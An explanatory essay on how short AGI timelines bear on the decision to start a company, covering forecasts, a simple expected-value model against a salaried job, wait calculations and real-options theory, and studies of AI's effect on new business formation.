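# Whether to start a company when AGI may be near

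## How short AI timelines affect the decision to start a company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and an estimate of the date is called a *timeline*. In a careful timeline, the probability is spread over many years. A timeline counts as short if its median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, is about five years away or less. Many technology founders and investors now have short timelines.

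A successful company usually takes about a decade to pay its founders, and on a short timeline AGI will probably arrive first. AGI might make the product worthless by letting customers build their own, or it might make the company more valuable if the company owns something AGI cannot copy. A salaried job may not survive AGI either, so the decision depends on whether AGI would hurt the company more than it would hurt the alternatives.

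### How a venture-backed company pays its founders

Venture capital firms use money from investors such as pension funds and endowments to buy shares in young private companies. They expect most of these companies to fail and a few to grow enormously. A company sells its shares in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. In each round it issues new shares for cash, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. If a company sells a fifth of itself in each of four rounds, the original owners end up with 0.8^4 of it, or about 41%. They accept this because they hope the money will help the company grow so much that their smaller share is worth more.

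Founders draw a salary, often a modest one, and hold the rest of their reward in shares. These usually *vest* over four years, meaning the founder gradually earns the right to keep them. A founder who leaves after two years typically forfeits about half. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell before the *exit*, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock market. Some founders get part of the money earlier by selling a few shares to investors in a later funding round.

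Startups usually take many years to reach an exit. *VC startups take decade(s) to build* (Walker, 2025) uses data from Carta, whose software startups use to track who owns their shares. It gives the median company age at each funding round in 2025, counted from incorporation: 1.3 years at seed, 2.8 at Series A, 4.7 at Series B, 6.2 at Series C and 8.3 at Series D. Many companies then raise further rounds or wait years for a listing, and Walker tells founders to expect a decade, probably more. The medians cover only companies that reached the round in question, and many never do. They fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, which Walker tentatively attributes to AI startups raising rounds quickly, and he considers the drop temporary.

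The *horizon* is the number of years from founding to the expected exit, or to another result the founder wants. For a venture-backed company, ten years is a reasonable, slightly optimistic estimate. Four years fits a founder who plans to sell early. By then the founder's shares have usually vested, and the median company is between its Series A and Series B.

### Where AGI forecasts stand in late 2026

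The shortest of the well-known forecasts became shorter in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. This surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose most aggressive model-based forecast had given such a speed-up a chance below 4% less than three months earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

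Others have reached similar views. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, again assuming no slowdown (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, had spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He now expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026).

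Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is at the longer end, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, expects superintelligence in 2027. When they debated in late November, their views were closer than those dates suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Even Erdil's estimate would worry most people about to sign a ten-year lease, because it implies a one-in-five chance of such AIs within about two years.

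The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the longest forecasts, which come from a large panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, said 2047. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel answered in April and May, before the METR estimate and much else.

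The recent record favours the shorter forecasts, though not the very shortest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important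 open problems.

The track record covers only eighteen months, and most of it concerns benchmarks and the revenue of AI companies. The cautious forecasters did well on the wider economy. As Todd points out, most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This matters to founders at least as much as AI's progress in mathematics, because a model that can do a customer's work takes no business from anyone until someone uses it.

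Medians also change a lot. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 by November, as he recounts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A founder who relied on Lifland's AGI median in November 2025 would have expected to have about nine years. One year later, Lifland and his co-authors saw at least a 35% chance that AGI would arrive within fourteen months.

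One reasonable response to short timelines is to stop relying on a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and that most forecasters themselves have wide distributions around their medians. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord lists founding a company, writing a book and completing a PhD among the actions that can bring large benefits, but only after a number of years.

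### What counts as AGI

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era. Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year.

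ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, the test on which Astra did best, said it did not claim the model was AGI. The test puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules. Astra scored 99.9%, but 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), notes that it did so using special OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, it scored 62.7%. It scored 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that resembles ordinary office processes. These results are impressive, but Astra is still some way short of doing nearly all economically valuable mental work.

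People disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could discuss almost any topic. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks it is still missing, because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading (both positions are described in Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). AI companies also differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, and Anthropic prefers to talk about "powerful AI" and its risks (吴). Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below even though they could not name the step at which they entered it.

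AGI forecasts can depend heavily on the definition used. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this 69-year gap and recommends distinguishing between the capability, its deployment, and the transformation of society. It adds that even people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree a lot.

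Short timelines matter less to a founder if *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use, is slow. A company that sells accounting software loses its customers when they switch, which can be years after a laboratory trains a model that could replace it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the outlook of people who expect superintelligence soon into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly yield superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Someone who accepts the first two claims but doubts the third has a short timeline and fairly little reason to think that a new company is doomed.

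### A simple model of the choice

The simple arithmetic model below helps show what the decision depends on. Its outputs are meant as illustrations, not as forecasts.

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, given that it has not arrived already. With a median of M years, half of the probability is used up after M years, half of the remainder after another M years, and so on. The probability q that an exit X years away comes before AGI is then

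q = 2^(−X/M)

With a median of five years, for example, the yearly chance of AGI is about 13%.

| Median years to AGI (M) | Exit after 4 years comes first | Exit after 10 years comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 57% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% |
| 20 | 87% | 71% |

Real timelines have other shapes. Kokotajlo's timeline, when Ord described it, peaked a couple of years ahead and had a very long tail. A founder who has a full distribution can skip the formula and calculate q as the share of the probability that falls after the planned exit. Ord reasons in much the same way about books. A book needs about five years to have its effect, and Ord sees about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book has about an 80% chance of being in time.

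The same calculation with the other forecasts gives very different answers. Multiplying the expert panel's medians (80% of 25%) gives a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a company founded at the end of 2026 with a ten-year horizon would have a more than 80% chance of reaching its exit before AGI arrives. On the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, any exit after 2027 has at most a 65% chance of coming before AGI, and possibly less than 35%, unless someone slows AI down.

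Losing the race to AGI need not cost the founder everything, however. The *retained value*, r, is the share of the company's value that survives if AGI arrives before the exit. It is zero if customers can afterwards get the same product from an AI for next to nothing. It is one if AGI makes no difference. It can exceed one, for instance if the company owns a scarce physical asset that AGI makes more useful. With probability q the founder gets the full value, and with probability 1 − q the founder gets the fraction r of it, so the prospect of AGI multiplies the company's expected value by

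q + (1 − q)r

With a median of five years and a horizon of ten, a company with r = 0 keeps 25% of the value it would have had in a world without AGI. At r = 0.5 it keeps 62.5%, and at r = 1.5 the prospect of AGI raises its value to 137.5%. The value being multiplied already includes the risk that the startup fails for reasons unrelated to AGI, so that risk needs no separate term.

### Comparing the company with a job

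AGI also threatens what a founder gives up to start a company, so a loss of three quarters is not a decisive argument against founding. What the founder gives up is the *opportunity cost*, which is mostly the salary, and perhaps the shares, that an employer would have paid.

Suppose the alternative to starting a company is a job that would pay a steady salary for ten years, but the pay stops if AGI arrives. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the expected number of paid years is (M / ln 2)(1 − q), where M is the median number of years until AGI and q is the chance that AGI takes more than ten years. For a median of five years, that comes to 5.4 paid years. The job therefore keeps 54% of its value, compared with 25% for a company that retains no value if AGI arrives within the ten years.

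| Median years to AGI (M) | Job keeps | Company with r = 0 keeps | r at which both keep the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 54% | 25% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 85% | 71% | 0.47 |

All rows assume a ten-year horizon. At r of about 0.39, with a median of five years, the company and the job lose the same proportion of their value, so taking AGI into account doesn't change which is the better choice for the founder.

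The break-even point of 0.39 depends only on the cases in which AGI arrives within ten years, because if it arrives later, both the founder and the employee get everything they hoped for. In those cases the employee has collected 3.9 years of pay on average, or 39% of the ten-year total, and the founder has collected r. On these assumptions the break-even point can't exceed one half, whatever the median and the horizon, because a constant yearly chance makes AGI more likely to arrive in the first half of any period than in the second. A short timeline therefore makes founding *more* attractive relative to the job for anyone who expects the company to keep more than half of its value through AGI.

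Below the break-even point, a short timeline is a reason not to start a company, but it may not be decisive. With M = 5, X = 10 and r = 0, the company has to be worth about 2.2 times as much as the job, ignoring AGI, to be the better choice. A founder who thinks it is worth five times as much should still start it, but one who thinks it is worth only 1.5 times as much should take the job.

In this model, the horizon X and the retained value r can matter as much as the median time to AGI, M, though people arguing about whether to found a company tend to focus on M. If M is five years, X is ten years and r is zero, the company keeps 25% of its value. Doubling M to ten years raises that to 50%. So does halving X to five years, since q depends only on the ratio of X to M, and so does raising r to one third. Founders can't do much about the date of AGI, but their choice of business largely determines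 both r and X. Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out discounting, though most people would rather have money now than in ten years. Discounting makes the company less attractive even if AGI never comes, because a salary is paid along the way and the exit comes at the end. If the founder discounts the future by 10% a year and collects any retained value in year ten, the break-even r for a median of five years also rises, from 0.39 to about 0.47.

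The arrival of AGI could also go very badly. Christiano, in Patel's account, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A founder who takes this risk seriously has to average r over the bad outcomes as well as the good ones. If a company would keep 80% of its value when things go well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves it worthless, then r is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. An employee's savings would be worthless too, but the employee would already have benefited from the salary they had spent.

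The job in the model pays a flat salary, but the people most likely to face this decision often have a better offer. A *frontier lab*, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models, also pays its staff in shares, which may well rise in value as AGI gets nearer. If half the value of an offer is in shares that keep all their worth when AGI arrives, the offer keeps 77% of its value, compared with 54% for the salary alone, and the break-even r rises to about 0.69. This makes it much harder for a new company to be the better choice, and harder still if AGI makes the shares more valuable. The model is also harsh on the job when it assumes that a founder could carry on after AGI but employees would lose their salaries at once. If diffusion is slow, wages will continue for a time, so the job will keep some value after AGI too.

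Some founders mainly want a result other than money, such as a certain medicine or safer AI, and they can reach it years before an exit or without one. The formula for q still works with X as the time to that result, but the comparison with a salary is much less useful. Such results can also take a long time. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It took 17 years of compounding growth to reach more than 10,000 members.

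Finally, the model assumes that the founder chooses once and keeps to that choice for ten years. In practice, founders can close a company after two years, losing two years of salary rather than ten, and employees can resign. The value of being able to decide later, when more is known, is called *option value*. It is large when forecasts change by several years within one year, as Lifland's did. It favours whichever path is easier to leave, which varies from person to person. A founder with a dozen employees and a board may find it harder to quit than a lab researcher would, but a lab may not repeat an offer that a founder once turned down. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Founders could do the same. They could also delay starting the company,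 and since better AI may let a later starter build the same product faster, the value of delay needs a separate calculation.

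## Whether to wait for better AI before starting

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks he started at least two large projects too early. "We could have waited," he writes of both in an early 2024 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. One was a game he built with the board-game designer Justin Gary to lead teams through inventing things. Teams often came up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. While the two were discussing an improved version, OpenAI's GPT-4 turned out to be better than most people at generating ideas, so Mollick wrote instructions for the model instead. It produces a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. The other was Wharton Interactive, where his team spent nearly a decade on games that teach business skills and on software for making more of them. By the time of the essay, prompts could do much of what that software did.

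Mollick suggests that anyone planning a novel, a software project or a startup do a *wait calculation*, which compares starting now with starting later, when better technology would make the work faster. He suggests estimating how long the project will realistically take and how far AI could advance in that time, then asking whether waiting would save more time than it takes. He also suggests asking whether AI will do the whole job before the project ends, or change the reason for doing it.

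### Starships and slow computers

The idea of waiting comes from the study of interstellar travel. The physicist Robert Forward held that nobody should launch a mission that would take more than 50 years, because a faster ship would probably overtake it and the money would be better spent on engine research. In Centauri Dreams' *Incentive Trap 2* (2017), the space writer Greg Matloff recalls Forward's example of a ship that leaves today on a thousand-year voyage. A century later, somebody may be able to make the same trip in a hundred years, and the first crew will probably arrive to find people already living there.

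Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that there is a best time to leave. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, when the trip will take 145 years. Anyone who leaves earlier or later will arrive after them.

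Kennedy meant this partly as an argument for leaving. He worried that civilisations would postpone the voyage forever because a faster ship would always be coming, and he called this the incentive trap. After the best departure date, waiting longer delays the arrival. He added that leaving earlier may turn out to be better if growth changes.

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona applied the same reasoning to computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take 40 months on a current machine would finish just as soon if the researchers waited two years, bought a new computer and ran it for a little over a year.

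### The formula

Suppose a project would take D years with today's tools, and the tools improve at a continuous rate g, so that after t years they work e^(gt) times as fast. A founder who waits w years, and then does all the work with the tools available at that moment, finishes after

w + D·e^(−gw)

years. Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when one more day of waiting saves exactly one day of work, which happens when gD·e^(−gw) = 1. The best delay is therefore

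w = ln(gD)/g

if gD is greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, the founder should start at once. After the best delay, the remaining work always takes 1/g years, however large the project was to begin with.

So 1/g is also the length of the longest project that is not worth delaying. For computers that double in speed every 18 months, it is 26 months. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a 41.2-month calculation is best delayed by a year, and then finishes 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once. For spacecraft the threshold is much longer. According to Centauri Dreams, the astrophysicist René Heller found that the top speed of human vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since the steam locomotive, and concluded that a trip to a star isn't worth delaying if it would take less than about 22 years. Kennedy's result fits the same formula if the speed of ships grows by about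 0.7% a year, half the 1.4% he quotes. This would make sense if the 1.4% refers to energy, since a ship's energy rises with the square of its speed.

If AI tools double in speed every year, g is 0.69 and the threshold is 1.44 years, or about 17 months. A two-year project should start 0.47 years from now. It will then finish 1.91 years from now instead of 2, about one month sooner.

That gain is small, and the forecast behind it could be wrong. Mollick lists this among the dangers of wait calculations, and *Simulations* (2012), a physics text that includes a version of the formula, cautions that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If the tools in the two-year example stop improving as soon as the founder begins to wait, the project finishes after 2.47 years, so the founder risks losing almost six months to gain one month. A chance of about 15% of this happening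 is enough to cancel the expected gain.

AI kept improving after Mollick wrote, so a founder who bet on progress in 2024 was right. But his two examples differ somewhat from the slow starship. Barnard's Star will still be there when the late ship arrives, whereas GPT-4 removed much of the reason to build a second version of the game. Changing the starting date doesn't help a founder whose product AI will soon provide almost for free. The retained value, r, measures that problem. Mollick also chose his examples with hindsight. His games taught students for years before GPT-4 existed, and waiting would have prevented that.

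### Projects that can change tools midway

A reader of One Useful Thing pointed out the analogy's main weakness, which is that a team already at work can switch to a new AI model the day it comes out, while travellers who have already left can't fit the new engine. The team also keeps its data, tests and understanding of the problem. The reader advised being ready to adopt progress rather than waiting for it.

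This changes the arithmetic completely. If the team always works with the latest tools, the amount of work it has done by time T, measured in years of work at today's speed, is the integral of e^(gt) from 0 to T, or (e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to D gives a finishing time of

T = ln(1 + gD)/g

The two-year project then takes 1.25 years if it starts now. Any delay makes it finish later, because the team loses whatever progress it would have made in the meantime.

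| Work with today's tools (years) | Best delay if stuck with first tools | Finish after that delay | Finish if starting now and upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.91 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.24 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 4.24 | 2.99 |

All rows assume that tools double in speed every year.

Most companies are somewhere in between. A startup can change its coding assistant in an afternoon, but it may be stuck for years with a factory, a product design or a model it trained itself. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu et al., 2022) analyzes a mixed case, the training of large AI models. If hardware, budgets and algorithms are all improving and the developer has to keep the ones it starts with, a run should last at most 6.5 months, because a longer one would lose to a competitor's run that started later. If the developer can keep buying better hardware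 during the run and only the algorithm stays fixed, the limit rises to 10.2 months. A project therefore gains less from starting late when it can upgrade more along the way.

Better AI also speeds up only some of the work. Suppose the two-year project consists of a year of programming and a year of winning customers' trust, which AI doesn't speed up. Only the programming counts as D in the formula for the best delay, so gD is 0.69 and the founder shouldn't wait, even if the programmers are stuck with their first tools. The order of the work matters more than waiting. If the founder spends the first year with customers and starts programming in the second, when the tools are twice as fast, the project takes a year and a half instead of two.

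### Saving effort instead of time

A founder may still want to wait to do less work. In the two-year example with free upgrading, the first month of waiting delays the finish by about 0.4 months and saves about 0.6 months of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the founder could do with the time and how much it matters to be early.

At the start of 2025, the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka argued that AI was making research code much faster to write, while progress on things like having ideas seemed slower. He resolved not to take on any bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. He suggests assuming that coding time halves every year, then writing down why the work has to happen this year when it would need only a quarter of the engineering in two years.

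Paleka applied this to five papers he had contributed to in 2024 and judged about half of them mistimed. One came from a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. Most of the work had gone into the software platform, and the models were soon out of date, so the same study would have taken less work and been more relevant in 2026. Another, on checking whether AI forecasters contradict themselves, was 56 pages long, when 15 pages written quickly might have been enough. But he thought a paper on stealing part of a commercial language model was well timed, because there is usually no reason to delay disclosing a security flaw.

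If coding time halves every year, the rate used in the table, a project that would take less than about 17 months today would never finish sooner by starting later. Many research papers take less time than that. The case for Paleka's rule is that he has more ideas than he can carry out, so he can work on the urgent ones while the others become easier. A founder usually has only one company, so the rule is less useful for deciding whether to start it. It is more useful inside the company, where a team with a long list of features can build the ones customers need this year and leave the heavy engineering until it is easier.

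Paleka made exceptions for work that removes an obstacle for other researchers, informs a current debate, or builds lasting skills. He thought he was a much better researcher after the year's papers, including the mistimed ones. People who replied to similar arguments put more weight on what early work teaches, since it often shows whether a project is worth finishing at all, whether by a person or an AI. Mollick calls the danger of missing out on learning by waiting a "learning trap". He writes that he could not have got an AI to help him build a game without his years of building them, but adds that a project meant for learning should be more experimental than one meant to produce something.

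A reader of Centauri Dreams described running a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. A $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours, but if the reader had not written and tested the code in 1982, they would have had nothing to learn from it then. The reader also noted that the wait calculation takes progress for granted, since nobody would have paid to develop faster computers if everybody had waited for them. A single founder can ignore this, because one more startup buying access to AI won't change how fast it improves.

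On a short timeline, waiting lowers a company's expected value, but the loss can be modest. Suppose the founder in the two-year example can upgrade freely and spends a year in a salaried job before starting. The work then takes 0.76 years instead of 1.25, so the product is ready about half a year later than if the founder had started immediately. If the later stages take as long as before, an exit planned for year ten moves to ten and a half. With a median of five years to AGI, the chance that the exit comes first falls from 25% to 23%, which lowers the expected value of a company that would retain nothing after AGI by about 7%. This assumes that no rival takes the market in the meantime.

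### What an option to invest is worth

Economists have a different argument for delay, which would hold even if technology stopped improving. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that most investments are largely irreversible, because the firm can't get its money back, and that the firm can often postpone them until it has better information. The chance to invest is then like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that waits can still invest if the project's value rises, and loses nothing if it falls. Investing today gives up this option, so a project should be worth at least its cost plus the option's value. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) presents this as a correction to the orthodox theory.

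McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated when a firm should invest in a project whose value rises and falls at random. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth and an annual standard deviation of about 14%, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. More uncertainty makes the option to wait more valuable and raises this threshold.

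The threshold falls if the project is losing value. When McDonald and Siegel assume that its value shrinks by an average of 5% a year, the threshold drops from 2 times the cost to about 1.2, and at 25% a year it drops to 1.04. They also consider the value suddenly falling to zero, for example because somebody launches a better or cheaper product, which affects the decision in the same way as a higher interest rate. AGI could be such an event. If the median time to AGI is five years and the chance of it arriving is the same every year, the risk is equivalent to adding about 14 percentage points to the interest rate, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 2 to about 1.3. The prospect of AGI also lowers the project's value, and the founder has to account for that before comparing the value with the threshold.

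A startup's value is far less certain than a standard deviation of 14% implies. At 55%, under the same formula, a founder should wait until the company is worth more than nine times its cost. That threshold falls to about 2.6 times if the median time to AGI is five years and AGI would wipe out the opportunity. Few people would ever start a company if they followed this rule.

Competition is one reason for founders not to wait. In McDonald and Siegel's basic model, an investor can wait indefinitely without a rival taking their place, but few founders can. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models several firms that each choose when to invest, taking account of the others. In that model, competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, and firms invest when the project is worth barely more than it costs. But where a second entrant can learn from a pioneer's expensive mistakes,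 each firm may wait for another to go first. Better AI could strengthen both effects, since it helps rivals launch sooner and copy what the pioneer has learned.

### Founding as an experiment

The option argument also depends on the investment being irreversible, and founding a company often isn't. A founder who gives up after a year or two will have learned something they could not have learned by waiting. Founders get news about AI whether or not they have started, but those who wait learn much less about whether customers want their product from their team.

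*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) illustrates the value of testing a project before committing to it. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average and nobody should undertake it. Now suppose a test comes out well one time in ten, and a project that passes has a 10% chance of success. A project that passes is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 more than it costs. Since this happens one time in ten, being able to give up after a bad result makes the project worth pursuing if the test costs less than $89.

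Venture capital data suggest that thinking harder in advance is a poor substitute for trying. About 55% of the American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money put in produced about half of all the returns. At one large and successful venture firm, the scores that partners gave startups when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the investments turned out. If professional investors can't reliably pick the winners among companies they have examined and chosen to fund, a founder is unlikely to learn whether a company will succeed by waiting a year.

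How much a founder loses when a company fails depends on what they can do next. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that earlier studies made founding look worse than it is because they left out the value of being able to try an idea and drop it. Manso followed the earnings of more than 5,000 Americans between 1979 and 2012, according to Magzter's *The Unexpected Payoff Of Failure*. Just over half of their spells of self-employment lasted two years or less, CEO Blog Nation reports. People who stayed self-employed earned 10% more than those in regular jobs, and those who failed and returned to a salary had lifetime earnings similar to those of colleagues who had never left (both results are from The Hustle's *According to New Research, You Should Probably Start Your Own Business*). Dillon and Stanton reach a compatible conclusion with a model of whole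 careers. In their model, the option of returning to paid work is valuable enough to reverse the finding of single-year studies that the median male worker should expect to earn less by working for himself.

These results are encouraging for someone who wants to try founding for a year or two, but most self-employed people don't run venture-backed startups. Those who try it may be unusually capable, in which case their later salaries show little about how the attempt affected them. The evidence also comes from decades in which a failed founder could expect to return to much the same labour market. If the median time to AGI is five years, there is about a 76% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of a two-year attempt. If it has, the founder's old job may be gone, but they would have lost it even if they had stayed.

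A short experiment therefore has much of the appeal of waiting, because the founder commits little and can still change course when AI improves. It also produces information about the business, which waiting doesn't. Whether it is worth running depends on its cost. In the example from Kerr and colleagues, nobody should pay $100 for the test, but if better AI cuts the cost to $50, the project becomes worth trying.

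## How AI has changed the cost of starting a company

Americans filed 5.6 million applications to start businesses in 2025, and applications have risen 24% since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The figures come from a Citadel Securities note based on Census Bureau data, and PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* credits AI with the rise. AI may well be part of the reason, but much else changed after 2022. An application is only a request for a tax number, and many applicants never hire anyone.

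Several groups of economists have tried to separate the effect of AI from everything else. The largest data set comes from China.

### New companies in China

The China study covers all 12.8 million companies that registered between 2021 and 2024, excluding household businesses. The researchers divided the country into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about five square kilometres each. In 6% of the cells, someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which the researchers took as a sign that people there would know how to use new AI tools. They then compared how registrations changed in these cells and in others in the same city after ChatGPT's release.

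For example, if quarterly registrations per cell rose from 20 to 30 in a city's AI cells and from 3 to 5 in its other cells, the estimated effect would be 10 minus 2, or 8 firms. Anything that adds the same number of firms to both kinds of cell cancels out. ChatGPT wasn't officially available in mainland China, but developers reached it through foreign accounts, and Chinese companies soon released similar chatbots.

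The researchers estimate that each AI cell gained five extra firms a quarter. Over two years, this adds up to about 410,000 firms, or 6% of all registrations. Small firms, those with less than 1 million yuan of registered capital, account for the whole increase. Each AI cell gained 7.7 small firms a quarter and lost 3.1 larger ones.

Retail and business services grew the most. In software and IT services, the estimate was only 0.06 firms per cell, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true effect there may be zero. This makes the study hard to apply to venture-backed startups, many of which sell software.

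First-time founders drove the growth in small firms. The share of small-firm founders who had started another company in the previous three years fell by 2.5 percentage points, from about 18%. Teams also shrank very slightly. The average firm had 0.02 fewer shareholders, and the average executive team of two had 0.016 fewer members.

The effect on total registrations disappeared when the researchers used patents unrelated to AI to pick the cells, and it averaged close to zero when they picked cells at random. It remained when they left out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. But one cell had 9,678 new firms in a single quarter, and capping the most extreme 0.1% of values lowered the estimate from 5.0 firms to between 2.5 and 3.7, depending on how they applied the cap. At the lower figure, AI would explain about 3% of registrations.

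The larger problem, which these checks don't solve, is that the AI cells were already much busier, with around 40 new firms a quarter compared with two or three in the average cell without AI patents. Registrations across China rose by about 15% between the two years before 2023 and the two years after. If they had risen by 15% in every cell, each AI cell would have gained about six firms and each of the others less than one, and the study's method would have shown an effect of roughly the size it found. The findings that small firms increased and larger ones decreased have the same problem, because both changes also happened nationwide. AI may have caused the nationwide change, but the comparison between cells is weaker evidence for this than it seems. China also ended its strict COVID controls in December 2022, which probably helped shops and restaurants in busy districts most.

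At a webinar on the study, Hui Chen, a finance researcher at MIT, suggested that AI patents may just mark places where innovative people gather (Chen 2026, *AI as “Co-founder”*). Chen also asks whether small, marginal firms are replacing ambitious ones. Using rough assumptions about the average firm of each size, Chen calculates that the capital newly registered each year fell by about 1.2 trillion yuan, compared with total private investment of 25 trillion yuan in 2024. Registered capital is a promise to invest over several years, so actual investment may have fallen by much less.

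### Startups in the United States

American studies compare industries instead of neighbourhoods. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) ranked industries by how much of their work resembles the tasks people give to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. After 2022, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in the top half than in the bottom half. A University of Chicago dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), gives a lower estimate of more than 10%. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which covers only the kind of startup that venture capitalists fund, found a 6% increase. The studies define startups and exposure to AI differently, but all of them find an increase.

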